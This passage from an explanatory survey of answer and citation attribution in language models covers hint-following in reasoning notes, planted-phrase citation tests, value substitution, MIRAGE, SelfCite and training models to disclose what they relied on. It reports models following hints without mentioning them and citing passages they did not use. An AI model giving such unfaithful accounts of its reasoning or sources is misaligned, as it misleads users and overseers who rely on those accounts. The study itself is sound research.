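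The researchers checked the measures on difficult science questions with an added hint, using only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency and gradient measures, but it scored as less faithful on the measure that blocks attention to the notes. This check is weak because, with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

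Training can make a model rely more on shortcuts. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed the hints, often without mentioning them in its notes. Changing the hint in the prompt also came to affect the answer more than changing it in the notes. When the researchers let only the notes' tokens contribute directly to the training updates, the notes kept more of their influence on the answer, and the model mentioned the hint in them more often.

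Even information that passes through the notes may not appear in their wording. When the model can't attend to the prompt while answering, it can still use the notes' hidden states, which it computed with access to the prompt. The counting experiments in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* show that such states can affect what a model writes next, beyond the effect of the words themselves. In unnumbered lists of records, the researchers replaced the hidden states for one item with those for the next item. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, as if it had already listed it. It never did so when the researchers reinserted the original states. The copied states contained information about the record as well as the count, so the model may have been following the order of the records instead of counting.

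Three edits to the lease could help separate these routes. Suppose the model has written the notes at the start of this section. We then change the threshold from 30 to 90 days in different places and see whether the answer changes from "14 days" to "60 days":

| Edit | What a change to "60 days" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Change D, but keep the notes as they are | The model went back to the lease when it answered |
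| Change the threshold and the conclusion in the notes, but keep D | The model used its notes |
| Change D and let the model write new notes | The answer depended on D by some route |

In the first test, the model would recompute the notes' hidden states from the edited lease, so a changed answer could also mean that information from D passed through those states. To rule this out, we could reuse the notes' original hidden states. If the answer changes only in the second and third tests, the definition probably reached the answer through what the model wrote.

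## Whether the answer came from the document and whether its citations say so

Tracing is hardest when the document contains the answer and the model also knows it from training. Suppose the law where the landlord lives allows 14 days' notice for tenants in arrears, as the lease does, and the model learned this rule in training. The answer "14 days" could then have come from either the lease or the model's parametric memory. Attention weights can't show which, because a head may attend to the right place in a document even when the answer comes from memory.

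Two experiments suggest themselves, and they can point in opposite directions:

| Change | New answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole lease | 14 days | The model didn't need the lease |
| Change X to 21 days | 21 days | The model follows the lease when it conflicts with memory |

The same model could produce both results. They show how it would answer with no lease or a different one, but not which source produced the answer when the two sources agreed. Both sources may have contributed.

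### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. They imagine a model that gets two documents and a question about the capital of Germany. One document names Berlin as the capital, while the other only praises Berlin's night-life. If the model could answer without the documents, its citation might be a *post-rationalisation*. It might cite the first document because that document matches the answer, which would be correct but unfaithful, or the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, which would be neither correct nor faithful.

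Some systems write an answer first and then search for sources to attach to it, so their citations are unfaithful by design. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model with a better chance of citing faithfully. The company Cohere had trained it to answer from supplied documents. They gave the model real search questions, each with five Wikipedia passages.

Researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", from each answer, added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase states no fact by itself, so a model that cites passages for their content has no reason to cite the altered passage.

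| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues' conclusion that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is too strong, because 57% is the highest rate at which planted phrases attracted citations in any condition. The model also repeated the original statement in only 63% to 70% of its new answers. The researchers acknowledge assuming that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

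### What the planted words add

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore repeated the experiment with a control that leaves out the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and planted four words at a time. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

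If the model hadn't cited a passage before, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt. The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. It cited these 100% of the time without planting and 79% to 90% of the time after planting, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that planting caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

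The effect for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited was 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 points on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9 points on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan's estimate of one citation in seven comes from the Wikipedia results, but pooling those three sets gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

These figures come from tests in which somebody planted a phrase, so they don't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Still, the results fit van Dort and Heuss's finding that shallow cues influence which passage a model cites.

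A citation that moves doesn't show that the answer came from memory either, because the model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong one.

### Changing the value in every passage

*Counterfactual value substitution* tests the source of the answer more directly. Abbas and colleagues carry it out in three steps:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages.
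2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.

They count the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer contains the false value, and from memory if it repeats the original value. They leave out questions that contain the value.

For example, researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in every passage, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is false, but it came from the passages. When they changed the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, none of which now contained that year.

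Abbas and colleagues asked six models 800 questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. They could classify between 417 and 498 claims per model:

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
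| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two citation rates are nearly equal for the four larger models, so the presence of a citation gives a reader almost no information about where the claim came from.

Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often. The difference between the smallest models and the largest is clear, but those between the 3B, 7B and 14B models could be due to chance. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. All six models are small by current standards, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues in much larger ones.

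The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that refuses to date the iPhone to the nineteenth century is behaving sensibly, so results for the larger changes partly reflect how well models reject absurd claims. Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest change the closest to a fair test. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 5.4% when the prompt had no worked examples of cited answers and 12.6% when it had four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

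### Problems with the labels

The first version of the protocol changed the passages but not their titles. A passage might say "2029" under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model could read the original year from the title and the protocol would wrongly count this as memory. The researchers found the error when people checked 97 labels and disagreed with 18, including 15 for this reason. Correcting it lowered the share of answers counted as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

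Abbas and colleagues had to discard the 19% to 24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither value. If these cases differ from the rest, the rates are biased, and the protocol offers no way to check.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B gave an answer that contained the false value from the passages, the value from its memory and an objection to the source. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, for example, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The protocol hadn't anticipated such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

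Human judges would also have attributed a larger share of the answers to memory. Three annotators each read 120 of the model's answers without seeing the protocol's labels, and their majority verdict agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the majority verdict was that the answer came from memory, while the label was that it came from the passages. Most of these answers followed the passage but also objected to it.

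Even with perfect labels, a model's response to an edited passage might not show where its original answer came from. The model might use a passage when the passage agrees with its memory but reject the edited version. It might also answer from memory when the two agree and defer to the passage when they conflict. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, which is a close proxy for the answer's source only when the false value is plausible.

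### Detecting an answer from memory

Substitution requires a new answer for every claim and works only if there is a value to replace. Abbas and colleagues therefore tested whether ten cheaper methods could identify the claims it had attributed to memory. These are average AUROCs over the six models for some of them:

| What the method measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| How the document changes the model's probabilities at the disputed value | 0.79 |
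| How it changes them over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The effect of deleting each passage in turn | 0.61 |
| Whether any passage implies the claim | 0.51 |

In this comparison, ContextCite was run only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507 and leave-one-out scored 0.541. Neither is much better than guessing, because when a passage is deleted, the model can still draw the answer from other passages or from its memory.

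Checking whether a passage implies the claim was also no better than chance, even when the checker read only the cited passage. The four checkers seem to have been poor at comparing dates. The researchers had removed the model's answer from every passage, so a careful checker would have noticed that the model wrote "1977" and the passage gave "1952". Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't explain this result, because no passage contained the model's answer. Their argument does apply to unedited documents, where the passage supports the claim whether or not the model used it.

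The best method looks at how uncertain the model is when it generates the disputed value. With H for the entropy of its next-token probabilities at that point,

change = H without the document − H with the document

If the document reduces a model's uncertainty about the year only slightly, that suggests the model answered from memory, because a model that has memorized 1977 is fairly certain even without the document. The uncertainty falls sharply when the model has to get the year from the document.

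However, the comparison adds nothing to the run without the document. On Qwen2.5-7B, uncertainty without the document had an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.776 for the change in uncertainty and 0.501 for uncertainty with the document. So the method detects what the model already knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. On those 220 claims, which are the hard case, the AUROC fell to 0.651.

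That is too weak to act on, because if a system used this method to warn readers about claims the model made from memory, more than half of its warnings would be wrong on every model tested. The method also depends on being given the token to examine. When it searched the whole answer for a suspicious number instead, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Abbas and colleagues didn't test methods that read attention or hidden states, which may contain more information about what the model used. One such method, from Kahardipraja's *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, distinguishes between attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt and heads that store facts, and uses them to trace the source of an answer.

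### Separating known text from new text

Another approach is to control what the model knows. Trinh and colleagues further trained models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held out a second. They wrote contexts that mixed three segments from each collection, and selected questions that the models could answer without context only after the further training. They then tested whether attribution scores could be used to identify which segments came from the documents the model had trained on.

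The tests used ContextCite and three other methods, with rules that treated a low score as a sign that a segment contained something the model already knew. The best accuracy was 0.52, and guessing would give 0.5. Changing the cut-off did not improve the result. The extra training also changed which segments ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

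The test is somewhat unfair to the methods because its labels record whether a segment's source was in the training data, not whether the model used the segment to answer. A segment from outside the training data may be irrelevant to the question, in which case a low score is correct. In practice, though, someone who sees a low score can't tell whether the model ignored the segment or already knew what it contained.

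### MIRAGE: comparing runs with and without the document

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced MIRAGE in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The method uses the same kind of comparison to identify which words of an answer need a citation, then searches for the part of the document that influenced those words.

For each answer token i, the method calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the document and without it:

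mᵢ = KL(P with the document, P without it)

It selects tokens for which mᵢ is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. For each selected token y, it finds the token y′ that the model would have generated without the document. Each document token j then gets the score

aⱼ = ‖∇ⱼ [p(y) − p(y′)]‖

where both probabilities come from the run with the document. The gradient ∇ⱼ measures how sensitive the gap between them is to small changes in token j's vector. MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

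Suppose the model would have written "30 days" without the lease. MIRAGE selects "14" because the lease changed the probabilities there, then searches for the words that favoured "14" over "30". These should include the "14" in X and perhaps something in D.

If the model would have written "14 days" even without the lease, removing the lease barely changes the probabilities, and MIRAGE probably won't cite anything for "14". Even if MIRAGE selected it, y and y′ would be the same token and every score would be zero. Omitting the citation is right if the answer came from memory. But Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages for most of the values it already knew, so MIRAGE could easily leave an answer uncited even though changing the lease would have changed it.

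Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's results with human judgements of which documents supported an answer, in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time, and tuning its threshold on 142 labelled examples raised this to 86.7%. A separate model that checked whether each document implied the answer reached 84.2%, with the help of machine translation. Because the annotators judged which documents supported the answer, these figures don't show that MIRAGE found the documents that caused the model to give it.

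Asked about library alarms, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. It cited a passage about stopping a home security siren with a code, and the entailment checker accepted the citation. MIRAGE attached no citation. Qi and colleagues consider the omission correct because cancelling an alarm is different from preventing one. But the model could have misread the passage and still got the idea from it, and they didn't test this by editing the passage.

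### Rewarding answers and rewarding citations

Developers now train many models to search for information by rewarding them for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it this way, and planted phrases for all four models.

The agents did no better than the original model. On one set of questions, their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original. Only one of twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one the agent did worse by 3.0 percentage points. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave every model the same passages, although the agents had learned to search for their own. Still, the result is unsurprising,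 because an agent usually gets full reward for a right answer even if its citation is wrong.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward the citation itself by deleting text. The reward combines the two deletion tests described earlier, on a log scale: how much probability a statement loses without the cited text, and how well it holds up with only that text. The probability with the whole document cancels out, which leaves

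reward = log p(A | E alone) − log p(A | C without E)

where A is now one statement of the answer, E is the text cited for it and C is again the document.

With the invented probabilities from the comprehensiveness example, the reward is higher for citing the right pair, D and X (log(0.76/0.04) = 2.94), than for citing N and X (log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30).

For each statement, the model generates ten possible citations, and SelfCite keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers also trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The chosen citations tended to be longer, so the researchers padded shorter originals with random nearby sentences. Without this padding, the model learned to write longer citations rather than better ones, and its F1 on two-hop questions was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

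On a benchmark of long documents, choosing the best of ten citations raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, and combining this with training raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o scored these citations by whether the cited text supported the statement. Rewarding citations for their causal effect on the answer therefore improved support, which is useful for a landlord who wants to check an answer. But Chuang and colleagues didn't test whether the new citations were also more faithful.

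Trinh and colleagues criticise this kind of reward because it fails when the model already knows the answer. If "14 days" has a probability of about 0.80 whatever the model reads, every possible citation gets a reward close to zero. The choice among D, X and an irrelevant clause would then depend on noise.

Benchmarks that score the answer and its evidence together also mostly measure whether the evidence supports the answer. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asks for the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts they contain and the answer, and compares each part with human annotations for 1,124 questions about long PDFs. At best, a model gave a complete chain of evidence for 29% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9% of the questions correctly, but its F1 for locating the exact regions was 39.7. A reader therefore often can't verify a correct answer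 from the evidence supplied with it. The scores also don't show which evidence the model used, since it could answer from memory and then find the right region.

### Training a model to state what it relied on

A model could also learn to tell the user whether its answer depended on the information supplied. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to end each response with a line that begins "RELIED ON", followed by what the answer depended on, or "none".

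To check these statements, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. In the lease example, suppose the model answers "14 days" with the lease. If it gives that answer at most once without the lease, the lease was influential. If it gives the same answer three or four times, the lease was not. The researchers don't score cases in between. They measure accuracy as

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of influential cases the model discloses + share of other cases in which it credits nothing)

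A model that always names the source, or never does, scores 0.50.

In a test of eleven frontier models on trivia questions that came with a user's suggested answer, scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. When the suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the models disclosed it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini disclosed it in 71%, but also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

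The CREDIT training method rewrites only the last line of a model's own responses to match the result of the removal test. If the suggestion influenced the answer, the line names the suggestion and adds that the model would not have given the answer without it. Otherwise, the line becomes "RELIED ON: none". Training on these responses raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and four open models reached between 0.85 and 0.90.

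A model could score fairly well by saying the suggestion influenced its answer whenever the two agree. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion. On those answers, Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77. When they shuffled the training labels, the score stayed at 0.50. Training the model to admit the influence in its written reasoning didn't help the user much, because the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final statement scored 0.50.

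The test closest to document question answering used passages that argue for a wrong answer to a science question. After Qwen3-8B was trained on user suggestions, short retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, its score on these new passages rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. The results depended on which sources the training covered. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. The score for notes in the system prompt, which none of the training covered, barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63.

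Across six kinds of information pooled together, Qwen3-8B was still wrong about 16% of the time after training when it reported whether the information had affected its answer. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the model said it had relied on information that had made no difference. In 48 of them, the information merely agreed with the answer the model would have given without it.

The removal test also settles, by definition, whether an answer the model already knew came from the document. Suppose a lease allows 14 days, and the model knows that the law does too, but would answer "21 days" if the lease said so. Zhou and colleagues would train it to write "RELIED ON: none", because it gives the same answer without the lease. Abbas and colleagues would count the answer as coming from the lease, because it changes when the lease does. Zhou and colleagues say that "none" means only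 that removing the information didn't change the answer, and that the information may still have reinforced it. But a landlord who reads "none" under an answer about her own lease would probably conclude that the model had ignored it.
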